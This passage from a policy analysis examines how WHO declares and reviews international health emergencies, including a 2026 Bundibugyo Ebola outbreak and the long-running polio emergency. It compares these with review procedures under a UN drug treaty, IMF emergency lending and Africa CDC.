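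The two studies disagree about the first case they share. According to Mullen and colleagues, the H1N1 committee considered the outbreak extraordinary when it advised a declaration, but the later study found no explicit mention of this. One of the H1N1 statements was only 217 words long, and readers of such short texts have to infer a lot. A single researcher did the later study's initial coding by hand. The general finding of inconsistency is credible because it rests on many cases, but the classification of any one statement is less certain.

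Both studies recommend standard guidance on how to interpret the definition, and Mullen and colleagues also recommend adding legal experts to the committees. The current definition is broad enough to support a declaration in almost any serious outbreak that might cross a border, so the outcome depends heavily on who is judging and what they fear most.

### May 2026: declaring before the experts met

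On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province in the eastern DRC. Four health workers had died there within four days. A laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested 20 samples from a nearby area with the standard Ebola test, and they came back negative. The test was designed to find the more common Zaire species of the virus.

Other samples went to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away. On 14 May scientists there found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples, and the next day identified it as Bundibugyo, a rare species with no licensed vaccine or treatment. That day the DRC declared an outbreak, and Uganda confirmed a case in a man who had travelled from the DRC and died in Kampala on 14 May.

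Tedros consulted the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda and declared the emergency early on Sunday 17 May. WHO's outbreak notice dates the decision to 16 May, so he may have made it on Saturday and announced it overnight. He gave his reasons in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The DRC then had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and Uganda had two confirmed cases with no apparent link to each other. The high share of positive samples, the clusters of deaths and the unconnected Ugandan cases suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the reported counts.

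Tedros treated missing information as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 it had been a reason to wait. He could declare the emergency without first getting the committee's view because neither government objected. He published advice to countries with the declaration, so they did not have to wait for formal recommendations.

The Emergency Committee met on 19 May and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. Tedros issued temporary recommendations on 22 May. It is unclear how much the committee's agreement proves. Anderson (2026), in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk*, quotes the committee's chair, Lucille Blumberg, as saying that its main aim was "to support the decision" as well as to judge whether there was an emergency. Experts who meet two days after a public declaration would need very strong grounds to contradict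 it. The evidence here was strong, though, and the committee would probably have agreed even if it had met before the declaration.

Declaring the emergency before the committee met saved about two days. That matters when an infection is spreading, but the outbreak had already gone on for much longer.

### How long the virus had been spreading

The first patient known to investigators, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. WHO described "a critical four-week detection gap" between the first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gave, 25 April and 14 May, are 19 days apart. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) gives a count of 20 days, based on official reports.

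The health worker was probably not the first person infected. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that the first case occurred around 1 April, and that the Red Cross thought three of its workers who died had been exposed in late March. A WHO specialist said on 20 May that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* describes four earlier unexplained clusters of haemorrhagic fever in the region, though it is not known whether Bundibugyo caused any of them.

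If the CDC's estimate is right, 46 days passed between the first case and the declaration. WHO received its first alert after 34 days, a laboratory detected the virus nine days later, and Tedros declared the emergency three days after that. A faster declaration procedure could have saved at most three days, unless Tedros had been willing to declare an emergency over an unidentified illness. The Regulations would allow that, but clusters of unexplained deaths are common enough in a war zone that doing so would risk many false alarms.

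Modelling by Imperial College London, cited by Akem and Oben, suggests that the DRC may already have had 400 to 800 cases by 17 May. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, said WHO had been "a little late" in identifying the outbreak. Tedros replied that Rubio might not understand the Regulations, under which WHO supports national surveillance but does not replace it. He was right about the rules, but late detection still puts neighbouring countries at risk. Detection was difficult because fighting in Ituri had displaced health workers and other residents, and because early symptoms resemble those of malaria and typhoid. The Director-General's power to declare an emergency cannot make up for late detection, because he can act only on what others have found.

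### Six months after the declaration

Akem and Oben count 125 confirmed cases in the DRC by 27 May. *National Ebola preparedness policy architecture and health system readiness* gives a count of 7,890 by 23 September, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November. Kenya and Nigeria have also had cases, but neither reported new ones in the weeks before the WHO update.

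The committee met again on 18 August and 17 November. Both times it advised that the emergency continued, and Tedros agreed. WHO reports that at the August meeting the experts called the epidemic's growth and spread in the DRC a matter of grave concern. Tedros issued new recommendations on 24 August and 25 November. In the November set, he asked for faster trials of vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Although the emergency was already known and the three-month deadline was automatic, each set came a day or two after the previous one was due to expire, unless he had extended it in the meantime.

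Uganda confirmed its first case on the same day that the DRC declared its outbreak, and both countries received the same declaration and recommendations. Uganda's outbreak was over by 27 August after 20 confirmed cases. The declaration therefore cannot explain why only Uganda stopped the virus. Most of Uganda's early cases had come from abroad, its health workers were not operating in a war zone, and its government moved quickly, postponing the Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

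In the DRC, responders could not carry out much of what WHO recommended. *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (Kabasele, Meyer et al., 2026) reports that the response had missed its targets for detection alerts, contact tracing, laboratory testing, isolation and safe burials. By then the outbreak was already the second-largest of Ebola in history. A government that fails to follow a recommendation may be defying WHO, or it may lack the roads, staff or control of territory to comply.

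The procedure succeeded in producing a declaration quickly, but the epidemic still grew. Nobody can know how it would have developed without the declaration.

### Governments that ignore the advice

Border restrictions are a better test of compliance, because governments can usually choose not to impose them. During the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, close to 25% of states imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice, according to *Provoking Barriers*. The other states complied, though some may never have considered imposing barriers.

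*Provoking Barriers* uses original data on the 2014 outbreak to argue that the declaration itself leads some governments to overreact. WHO announces that a disease threatens the world while asking countries to keep their borders open. A government faces almost no penalty for ignoring that request, but voters may punish it for letting in a single case.

The argument is plausible, but its causal claim is hard to prove. Directors-General declare emergencies when outbreaks are getting worse, and governments might have closed their borders anyway. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar outbreaks with and without a declaration, and there are very few of either.

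In May 2026 Tedros advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. He warned that people would use unmonitored crossings and that restrictions would hamper the response. Within days the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan based on nationality. Völkerrechtsblog reports that Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days and linked the measure to the football World Cup. South Sudan had no confirmed case at the end of May.

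Völkerrechtsblog calls such blanket bans disproportionate and questions whether they meet the conditions in Article 43 for measures stricter than WHO's advice. It cites studies of earlier outbreaks in which travel restrictions delayed the spread of disease but did not prevent it. A government might still want that delay when there is no vaccine, which gives some support to a short, targeted measure. It gives less support to a ban by nationality, which can exclude a Ugandan who has not been home in years and admit a foreign aid worker who has just left Ituri.

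The United States also arranged a quarantine centre for Americans on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenyan health authorities. Kenya's High Court suspended the plan, whereas WHO could only have asked for reconsideration.

### The American departure

The United States had already left WHO when the outbreak began. President Donald Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and the US government says it took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration also rejected the 2024 amendments to the Regulations.

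This break does not by itself explain the American travel ban, since Canada remained a member of WHO and also restricted entry. Article 43's conditions on such measures predate the amendments, so rejecting the amendments did not free the United States from them. About a quarter of states had ignored similar advice in earlier emergencies, when the United States was still WHO's largest funder.

The loss of money and surveillance probably matters more. The United States cancelled about 80% of the global health awards made by USAID, its foreign aid agency, and thousands of community health workers who watched for unusual illness lost their jobs. Völkerrechtsblog argues that, as a result, American officials learned of the outbreak only after it had crossed borders. WHO also had to cut programmes, including some in the DRC and Uganda. But when asked repeatedly about the American cuts, Tedros said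 it would be very difficult to attribute the late detection to funding alone, and pointed to the conflict and the unsuitable tests.

Tedros made the declaration despite all this, but the departure of one rich state can weaken detection before a declaration and the response after it.

### What a non-binding declaration can do

Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) notes that states have not complied with WHO's recommendations in past emergencies, so a sceptic could conclude that the declaration is only an announcement.

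But governments and courts relied on the COVID-19 declaration, which counts against this view. The measures might have been the same without it, since a government facing full hospitals would have found some other ground for acting. Even so, a finding by an outside body gives officials a reason that does not depend on their own word, which matters most where courts or opposition parties distrust them.

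WHO can also recommend that governments use powers that WHO itself lacks, in which case any binding force would come from national law. In May 2026 it recommended that the DRC and Uganda declare health emergencies under their own laws, as appropriate. It also asked neighbouring countries to treat even one suspected case as an emergency.

Funding is weaker evidence of the declaration's effect, because WHO and the European Union might have given as much for any large Ebola outbreak. Three days after the declaration, Tedros announced another $3.4 million from WHO's emergency fund, bringing the total to $3.9 million. The European Union gave €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. Völkerrechtsblog calls the help insufficient.

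The travel barriers count against the sceptic's view that declarations have no effect. If *Provoking Barriers* is right, a declaration leads some governments to quickly do the opposite of what WHO recommends, which does real harm to other countries. The committee that hesitated over Ebola in 2019 was worried about such consequences, and it would have had little to debate if declarations did nothing.

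## What reviews of WHO emergencies have examined and changed

Six kinds of review can follow a WHO declaration, but none clearly gives reviewers the power to cancel it. Under the Regulations, only the Director-General can end a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), so a government that thinks a declaration was wrong has to persuade the official who made it to end the emergency.

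WHO's reviewers can recommend ways to improve the next decision, but they can't change a decision while people are still living with its effects. A few of their recommendations became practice within three or four years. Others took more than a decade, and governments rejected several outright.

### Who can review a declaration

| Review | Who starts it | When it reports | Can it undo a declaration? |
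|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Committee, meeting after the declaration | The Director-General | Every few months while the emergency lasts | No, but it can advise the Director-General to end the emergency |
| Review Committee (Article 50) | The Director-General, sometimes at the Health Assembly's request | About one to two years after the declaration, in past crises | No |
| Periodic review by the Health Assembly (Article 54) | The Assembly | At no fixed interval | The Regulations give it no such power |
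| Dispute between a state and WHO (Article 56) | Either side, by taking it to the Assembly | No deadline | Unclear |
| Committee of all states (Article 54 bis) | The states that are parties to the Regulations | It meets at least every two years | No |
| Independent panel | Usually member states, who ask the Director-General to appoint one | About a year after the declaration, or later | No |

The Emergency Committee comes closest to correcting mistakes, because it works during the emergency. But its members often review their own earlier advice, and they answer only the Director-General's questions.

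The Director-General also chooses the Review Committee, but its members have more protection than Emergency Committee members. Under Article 52, he cannot alter their report without their consent, and he must pass it to the Assembly or to WHO's Executive Board, a smaller group of member states. The article also lets members who disagree attach a dissent. Article 49 gives Emergency Committee members no similar right to dissent in writing, although WHO's general rules for expert committees have also applied to them since the 2024 amendments.

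The Assembly has more power than any expert body. It can rewrite the rules, change the budget or refuse a Director-General a second term. But it knows little about what governments do with WHO's advice. Nannini and Burci (2024) point out in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* that the Regulations contain no mechanism for monitoring whether states follow recommendations. WHO's annual report to the Assembly gives only totals, broken down at most by region, so delegates cannot learn from it which governments ignored the advice.

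Article 56 sends a dispute between a state and WHO to the same Assembly, but does not specify what the Assembly may order. Delegates could press the Director-General to reconsider, but Article 12 leaves the decision to him alone, and the Assembly might not meet for months. No state appears to have used Article 56 to challenge a declaration.

The committee of all states is the newest of the six. In January 2022 the United States proposed a compliance committee to check whether governments were meeting their obligations. The version states adopted is "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and must work in a "non-adversarial, non-punitive" way, according to the text the European Commission reproduces. It is mainly meant to help governments carry out the Regulations and find the money to do so. A country harmed by a mistaken declaration could raise the matter there, but the committee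 could not rule on it.

### Swine flu: secret names and suspected interests

The first serious inquiry into a PHEIC concerned the first one declared, for H1N1 influenza. Director-General Margaret Chan declared the emergency in April 2009 and moved H1N1 to the top phase of WHO's separate pandemic scale in June. Governments ordered large amounts of vaccine, but most cases turned out to be mild. WHO kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret until the emergency ended in August 2010.

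Political scientists Tine Hanrieder and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen call the response excessive and opaque in *The WHO's new emergency powers* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2014). They report that journalists found close ties between many committee members and drug companies, which profited from the declaration. They also accuse WHO's staff of bending the criteria for the top phase to fit a disease with low mortality. In early 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators with no formal role in WHO, opened a public inquiry. The inquiry's report criticised grave shortcomings in how WHO made its decisions.

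WHO's own inquiry took longer. A Review Committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, began work in April 2010 and reported in May 2011, two years after the declaration. Its report also served as the first general review of the Regulations, which Article 54 required within five years of their taking effect. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance and noted that critics had produced no direct evidence of commercial influence on the decisions. It did criticise WHO for withholding the experts' names. WHO had done so to protect them from outside pressure, but the secrecy had fed suspicion that they had something to hide.

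These findings are compatible with what the journalists discovered, since an expert with industry ties can still give honest advice. The problem in 2009 was that nobody outside WHO could take those ties into account when judging the advice. The committee's conclusion about malfeasance would have been more credible if someone other than the Director-General had picked its members.

Fineberg's committee made 15 recommendations, including more openness about the Emergency Committee's members and their interests, a reserve of health workers for emergencies, and a fund that WHO could draw on immediately. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

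### Ebola: who was to blame for the delay

After the West African Ebola epidemic, the complaint was instead that WHO had declared an emergency too late. A special session of the Executive Board in January 2015 led to an independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB. The panel published its report in July 2015, eleven months after the declaration. It called the delay in declaring an emergency unjustifiable and found that WHO lacked both the capacity and the organisational culture to run a full emergency response.

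A Review Committee under Didier Houssin, a former head of public health in the French government, followed in May 2016. It put more of the blame on governments, which had not built the capacities the Regulations required, and advised against amending the text. This argument, like a similar one Gostin and Friedman made in 2014, explains the weak response better than it explains the late declaration.

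Member states acted before either final report was published. In May 2015 the Assembly agreed to create a contingency fund and a global health emergency workforce (Heath 2016, *Global Emergency Power in the Age of Ebola*). Fineberg's committee had asked for both four years earlier. In 2016 WHO merged its emergency work into a single programme with one line of command.

None of these changes set a deadline for convening the experts, so convening them late, which caused the longest delay in 2014, would still not break any rule.

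### COVID-19: a week lost, then a month

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked for an independent evaluation of the response to COVID-19. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, appointed two former heads of government, Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, to lead the panel. The panel reported in May 2021, more than 15 months after WHO declared the emergency and two years before the emergency ended.

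The panel thought Tedros could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, at the committee's first meeting. It was more critical of governments, many of which waited through February 2020 to see what would happen. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. It also favoured taking precautions before the evidence was complete, especially with respiratory infections.

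The panel also proposed limiting each Director-General to a single seven-year term, so that no one in the post would need to please governments to keep it. This would have made the Director-General more independent but less accountable, because refusing a second term is one of the few sanctions states have against a Director-General who misuses the emergency power. States kept the existing rule, which allows one re-election.

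A Review Committee under Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, reported the same month and made 40 recommendations. One was to create a new kind of formal warning for worrying events that did not meet the definition of a PHEIC.

### Which lessons became rules

| Recommendation | First made by a major WHO review | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the Emergency Committee's members | 2011 | Practice by 2014, binding since September 2025 | 3 years, then 11 more |
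| Contingency fund and emergency workforce | 2011 | The Assembly agreed in May 2015 | 4 years |
| A level of alert below the PHEIC | 2015, repeated in 2016 and 2021 | States left it out of the 2024 amendments | Not adopted after 9 years |
| Freedom for WHO to publish without a government's approval | 2021 | WHO "should" share what it knows if a government declines help, but most confidentiality rules remain | 3 years, in part |
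| Short-notice access for investigators | 2021 | States did not adopt it | – |
| A precautionary approach to declarations | 2021 | States kept it out of the binding text | – |

WHO could publish its experts' names without anyone's approval, and did so fairly soon. The fund and the workforce needed money from governments, which came only after a second crisis. States rejected or weakened the recommendations that would have reduced their control over information and access within their own borders.

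The proposed lower level of alert is an unusual case. Several inquiries had supported it and it would have required little of governments, but the Review Committee of 2023 doubted that it would help. A recommendation can therefore fail because later experts doubt it, as well as because governments resist it.

How long a change took is also a poor indicator of its value. The Assembly's 2015 decision gave WHO money it could spend within days, whereas the legal duty to name committee members mostly required what WHO was already doing.

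### Polio: temporary measures in their thirteenth year

Expiry dates are supposed to take effect without a reviewer. Under Article 15 of the International Health Regulations, each set of temporary recommendations expires after three months, and none can continue past the second World Health Assembly after the emergency is declared. The polio emergency is the best test of these two limits.

Chan declared the international spread of wild poliovirus a PHEIC on 5 May 2014. The first Assembly after that opened later the same month, and the second closed on 26 May 2015, so the recommendations should have ended by then. *Poliomyelitis* (2015), a WHO report prepared for the second Assembly, said that the Emergency Committee would consider whether to continue the recommendations past the meeting or whether standing recommendations would reduce the risk more effectively. The report presented this as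 a practical choice and did not mention a legal limit.

On 24 April 2015, WHO's polio emergency committee unanimously advised extending the temporary recommendations for another three months, according to a WHO statement reprinted in *POLIO* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2015). The World Health Assembly's resolution *Poliomyelitis* (2015) urged infected countries to implement the recommendations fully. WHO has kept extending them since. At its 45th meeting, in May 2026, the committee again agreed unanimously that the emergency continued, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*.

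WHO does not seem to have explained publicly how this fits with Article 15. One possible defence is that each renewal counts as a new determination, which restarts the time limit. The committee does decide afresh each time that the spread of polio "remains" an emergency. But if so, the limit could never stop a Director-General, who could restart it every three months.

A better defence relies on what states have done, since lawyers give some weight to how the parties to an agreement apply it. In May 2015 the Assembly knew about the polio recommendations and told countries to follow them. However, its resolution did not mention the time limit. In 2024 states amended the sentence containing the limit so that it also covers pandemic emergencies, but they did not loosen the limit for polio or anything else. The polio recommendations have therefore probably gone on longer than the Regulations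 allow.

COVID-19 is a similar case. Tedros declared the emergency in January 2020, and the second World Health Assembly after that met in May 2021. Nannini and Burci record that temporary recommendations remained in place for three months after he ended the emergency in May 2023.

WHO had practical reasons to keep the polio measures. In 2014 the committee feared that unchecked spread could defeat the effort to eradicate the disease. Pakistan was soon vaccinating an average of 370,000 departing travellers a month. WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020) reports 359 cases of wild polio in 2014, 22 in 2017 and 176 in 2019. If WHO had ended the emergency in 2017, it would have faced a resurgence two years later.

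The danger under review has also changed. Chan's declaration concerned wild virus, but from its seventh meeting the committee also considered vaccine-derived strains, as WHO's *Statement on the 8th IHR Emergency Committee meeting* reflects. These strains can arise where too few people are immune and the weakened virus in oral vaccine keeps circulating until it can paralyse again. They gave the emergency a second reason to continue. By early October 2020, the year's count was 409 cases from the main vaccine-derived type and 121 from wild virus.

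The recommendations also burden people who never agreed to them. In the 2020 version, WHO asked Afghanistan, Pakistan and three other countries to stop residents from travelling abroad without proof of polio vaccination. The demand may be reasonable, but Pakistanis who have faced it for twelve years could fairly question WHO's description of it as temporary.

In 2020, members of the polio emergency committee acknowledged concerns about the emergency's "lengthy duration" but called the situation extraordinary. They raised the same concern in November 2021 (WHO, *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee*), and in June 2022 they mentioned exploring other measures under the Regulations (WHO 2022). In December 2023 they named one such measure, a Review Committee that could advise on standing recommendations, but the temporary recommendations were still in force almost three years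 later.

WHO issued its first standing recommendations in August 2023, for COVID-19 and mpox. The Director-General must consult a Review Committee on such recommendations and submit them to the Assembly, a requirement that Nannini and Burci think was probably meant to give member states some political oversight. Polio has remained under temporary recommendations, which require neither step. This may make little practical difference, since the Assembly regularly discusses polio anyway, but delegates don't have to decide whether these measures should continue.

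The three-month limit has worked somewhat better, because it makes the committee reassess the situation. TravelHealthPro's *Polio* lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed at the 46th meeting, on 30 September 2026. Even so, the committee's three meetings in 2026 were at least four months apart. An extension took effect in May, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, but WHO did not publish the committee's statement until 25 August. Governments therefore received the full reasons for a three-month extension at about the time it was due to expire.

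### Experts making political decisions

J. Benton Heath, then a US State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, offers an explanation of why WHO's decisions attract criticism whichever way they go. International bodies that handle emergencies usually justify their authority by their expertise. In a crisis, though, they must decide what to do when facts are very uncertain and people disagree about what matters most. Science can inform that choice but cannot settle it, because it involves weighing one set of interests against another, which is political work.

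An official who presents such a choice as purely scientific overstates what the evidence can prove. If he admits that it is political, people can object that nobody elected him. Heath argues that decisions made in this position may have neither a scientific nor a political justification, using swine flu and Ebola as his main examples. The 2019 debate over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which came after his article, fits the argument well. The experts worried about border closures, but they formally advised that the outbreak did not meet the definition.

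Heath also sees a danger for weaker states in moving decisions from assemblies to expert bodies. Ordinary political oversight weakens, and governments with more scientists and larger ministries can influence the experts more easily. A country with few specialists may have hardly any presence in the expert discussions where decisions are made, despite its equal vote in the Assembly.

Under WHO's rules, experts advise on whether to declare an emergency, and the Director-General, whom member states appoint, decides. A strength of this design is that it can make responsibility clear, as it did when Tedros declared the mpox emergency in 2022 against the advice of most of the committee. But no other Director-General has overruled a committee on whether to declare, and in most cases the experts' advice has determined the decision.

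Heath proposes three principles for easing the tension, and each has a fairly clear application to WHO:

- *Managed decentralization* spreads decisions among several bodies while a central one coordinates them. Regional or national authorities could, for example, adapt measures to local conditions instead of receiving a single answer from Geneva.
- *Epistemic openness* means admitting more kinds of knowledge. An Emergency Committee could hear from economists, anthropologists and local health workers as well as epidemiologists.
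- *Forced dissent* makes disagreement part of the procedure. Someone would have to argue against the favoured decision, and governments would be able to read the argument.

The last of these seems the easiest to adopt, because a short minority opinion need not delay a declaration. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee split almost evenly, and governments would have learned more from a written case from each side than from the conclusion that it was too early to declare an emergency. Decentralization is riskier in a fast outbreak, because several authorities can be slower than one and each may wait for another to move first.

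Heath describes an emergency as a series of decisions that various people make, revise and reaffirm over time. This makes regular reconsideration more valuable than a verdict two years later, but only if those reconsidering are willing to end the emergency. The polio committee has met 46 times and has never advised ending its emergency.

### When emergency powers last and when they shrink

Kreuder-Sonnen developed a broader theory in a 2019 book, *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*. An organisation that takes exceptional powers in a crisis may keep them afterwards as part of its ordinary rules, or its members and critics may force it to give some back or accept new limits. He argues that the outcome depends largely on who wins the public argument about proportionality, in which supporters have to persuade people that the powers were necessary and worked, and opponents that the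 organisation went too far.

During the 2003 SARS outbreak, WHO's leaders issued travel warnings without clear legal authority. Most people judged the results a success, and in 2005 governments wrote a similar power into the International Health Regulations. By contrast, WHO's critics largely won the argument after swine flu, and WHO had to become more open.

The theory explains these two cases well, though "giving back" is a strong term for what followed swine flu. The Director-General could declare the same emergencies in 2012 as in 2009, and only the procedure around the decision had changed. The theory explains polio less well, because the polio measures became almost permanent with little public argument. They burden few influential governments, so few have had a reason to dispute them.

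Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen credit the reviews after swine flu with making WHO more transparent and accountable, but acknowledge that better procedure does not change which countries can obtain scarce medicines. A poor country may receive the names of the committee's members, their reasons and their evidence, and still be unable to get vaccines.

### Too bold or too timid

Defenders of WHO's power to declare emergencies reply that critics should worry more about late declarations than exaggerated ones. The swine flu declaration is the only one that a major inquiry attacked as exaggerated, whereas the panels on Ebola and COVID-19 both thought WHO had declared too late. Heath himself cautions against overstating WHO's power, since it is short of money and cannot enforce its advice.

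Reviews may even have contributed to the timidity. Critics attacked WHO for overreacting to swine flu in 2009, and in 2014 it hesitated for months over Ebola. The connection is plausible but hard to prove, because WHO had other reasons to hesitate, including the likely reaction of governments. These events do show that a reviewer can measure the wrong thing. On 22 August 2014, two weeks after the late Ebola declaration, Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen praised WHO's handling of the crisis as assertive and transparent. Their praise was reasonable by the standards that the swine flu inquiries had set, since WHO had published the names of the committee's members along with its recommendations. But those standards did not cover how long WHO had taken to convene the committee.

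The defenders are right about declaring emergencies, but their argument is weaker on ending them. The polio and COVID-19 recommendations both outlasted the time limit in Article 15, and none of the major inquiries made that a central complaint. A Director-General who declares an emergency late can expect a panel and a critical report within about a year, whereas letting temporary measures run on has so far drawn only a few sentences of concern from a committee that then agreed to extend them.

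## Other emergency powers and what a later review can do to them

Reviewers of a WHO declaration can criticise it but have no clear authority to cancel it. Other emergency powers have different rules. Under a UN drug treaty, any member state can demand a review that may reverse a decision. The US Congress can end a presidential emergency only with the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority.

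### A drug treaty that gives every state a right to review

Under Article 3 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1964), states can bring a new drug under international control before anyone has finished studying it. A party to the treaty or the World Health Organization (WHO) sends information about the drug to the UN Secretary-General, who forwards it to all the parties and to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of elected states. WHO then assesses whether people are likely to abuse the drug and whether it is as harmful as those already on the treaty's lists, or schedules.

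While WHO is working on this, the Commission may order provisional control. Every party must then treat the substance as a Schedule I drug, which means licensing its manufacturers and requiring import and export permits. *The Forms of International Institutional Law* (Gimenez Corte, 2010) notes that states have very rarely given an international organisation the power to make binding decisions of this kind. WHO's emergency recommendations, by comparison, are not binding.

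After the Commission amends a schedule, any party has 90 days from receiving notice to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council, another body of elected states, to review the decision. The other parties, WHO and the Commission then have 90 days to comment. The Council may confirm, alter or reverse the decision, and its ruling is final. The Commission's decision stays in effect until the Council rules.

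A state therefore gains little by requesting a review just to cause delay. It can also make the request without allies or a drug industry of its own. But the two 90-day periods can take six months. The treaty then sets no deadline for the Council, and the controls continue if the Council does nothing.

Provisional control has a more serious gap. The right to a review applies to decisions "amending any of the schedules", and an order for provisional control does not plainly amend one. Article 7 lets the Council or the General Assembly change the Commission's other decisions, but it excludes everything decided under Article 3. A provisional order may therefore escape both kinds of review. A lawyer could argue that it amounts to a temporary amendment, since it imposes the same duties, but the wording makes this difficult. The order also has no expiry date. It lasts until the Commission acts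 on WHO's finding, and WHO has no deadline.

In May 1964 the Commission changed the schedules, seven months before the treaty came into force. India's representative questioned whether it could do so, and the UN's lawyers advised that it could, as long as states received formal notice only after the treaty took effect. Gimenez Corte finds the possible legal grounds for the decision weak, but argues that it was valid until a body with the authority to annul it did so. In this case that body would have been the International Court of Justice. A government that thinks an emergency decision is unlawful is in the same position, and must obey it while looking for a body that can annul it.

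A review also does not change the categories themselves, which producers have heavily influenced. In the negotiations for an earlier drug treaty in 1931, Germany, the main producer of codeine, argued that strict control would make its exports more expensive. Negotiators put codeine in a category with lighter rules. A country that later asked for a review could dispute which category a drug belonged in, but the categories already reflected that bargain.

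### Fast loans from the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency. Its emergency procedure begins with a step similar to an emergency declaration. Under the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (1995), the Fund's managers make an initial judgment that a country faces a "truly exceptional situation" and tell the Executive Board immediately. They then negotiate economic policies with the government. Once they agree, staff aim to send the documents to the Board within about five days, and the Board can consider the loan 48 to 72 hours later.

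According to the IMF, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, then its managing director, said during the 2008 financial crisis that agreeing on a programme should take "two weeks at most". In 1995 some IMF Board members had worried that the emergency procedure had no objective criteria for an emergency. Others replied that an emergency would be difficult to define beforehand, and WHO's advisers later made the same argument about disease.

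The IMF's managers cannot lend on their own authority, so the Board approves loans very quickly beforehand rather than reviewing them afterwards. It can act this fast because it has only about two dozen members, who work full-time in Washington. Their votes depend mainly on quotas, the financial shares that countries hold in the Fund, and the United States alone has about a sixth of the total. A poor country that would suffer from its neighbour's financial collapse has almost no say in whether the IMF prevents it. A similar board for AI, with votes based on investment or computing power, could act within days but would leave the decision with the developer states.

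The IMF's Board expects a full review one or two months after it approves a loan. By then it can see how markets have reacted and ask the government to change its policies. In 2002 the IMF added stricter rules for unusually large loans. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, these require early informal consultation with the Board, a greater burden of proof in the loan documents and an evaluation afterwards. The early review may still affect later payments, but by the time of the final evaluation the government has probably spent the money.

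The IMF's *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund's Emergency Financing* (2020) describes another procedure, which the Board adopted in April 2020. The managing director, informed by WHO's assessment, first determines that a life-threatening pandemic is causing severe economic disruption across member countries. The Board may then agree that, for the next three months, it will consider urgent financing requests within five business days. Before that period ends, the Board must decide whether to renew the arrangement for up to three more months, and it can end the arrangement at any time.

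The Board renewed the procedure once, until 5 October 2020, when the pandemic was far from over. Under these rules, the official who makes the finding cannot extend its effects.

### Africa CDC's own declarations

African governments have given the African Union's health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the power to declare a public health emergency of continental security. It first used this power on 13 August 2024, over mpox, a day before WHO declared the same outbreak an international emergency.

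In 2026 WHO declared an Ebola emergency before Africa CDC did. Africa CDC had warned of the regional danger on 15 May, its director general recounts in the agency's *Ebola Response* (2026). It was still consulting its experts when Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, according to *Day Zero* (2026), a statement by the IPPS, an international secretariat that promotes faster vaccine development. Africa CDC made its own declaration the next day, Xinhua's *Africa CDC Declares Ebola Outbreak Public Health Emergency Of Continental Security* reports.

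The agency consulted more people beforehand than Tedros, who did not wait for his committee. It spoke to its expert group, led by the South African epidemiologist Salim Abdool Karim, as well as to the head of the African Union Commission and President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, according to Hejnu's *U.S. imposes travel ban as Africa CDC raises alarm over Ebola outbreak*. The one-day difference probably didn't affect the epidemic, but it suggests that being closer to an outbreak doesn't make an agency quicker if its leader has more people to consult.

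Africa CDC says the declaration empowers it to lead and coordinate the response across the continent. In practice the two organisations worked together, launching a joint six-month plan on 5 June and seeking $518 million for it (WHO, 2026). African Union governments oversee the agency, but no public procedure seems to let one of them demand a review of a declaration.

A second authority is most useful when the first fails to declare an emergency. During WHO's long delay over Ebola in 2014, nobody else had the job of declaring one. An African official with that power might have acted sooner, but would still have needed money from elsewhere. But two authorities can also disagree, and a government that wants to do nothing can then cite the less alarmed one.

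This approach would be harder to copy for AI. Africa CDC can judge an outbreak because African hospitals and laboratories have the patients and samples. A regional body set up by states that don't develop AI would have to get its evidence from companies on other continents.

### The Emergency Platform that states did not approve

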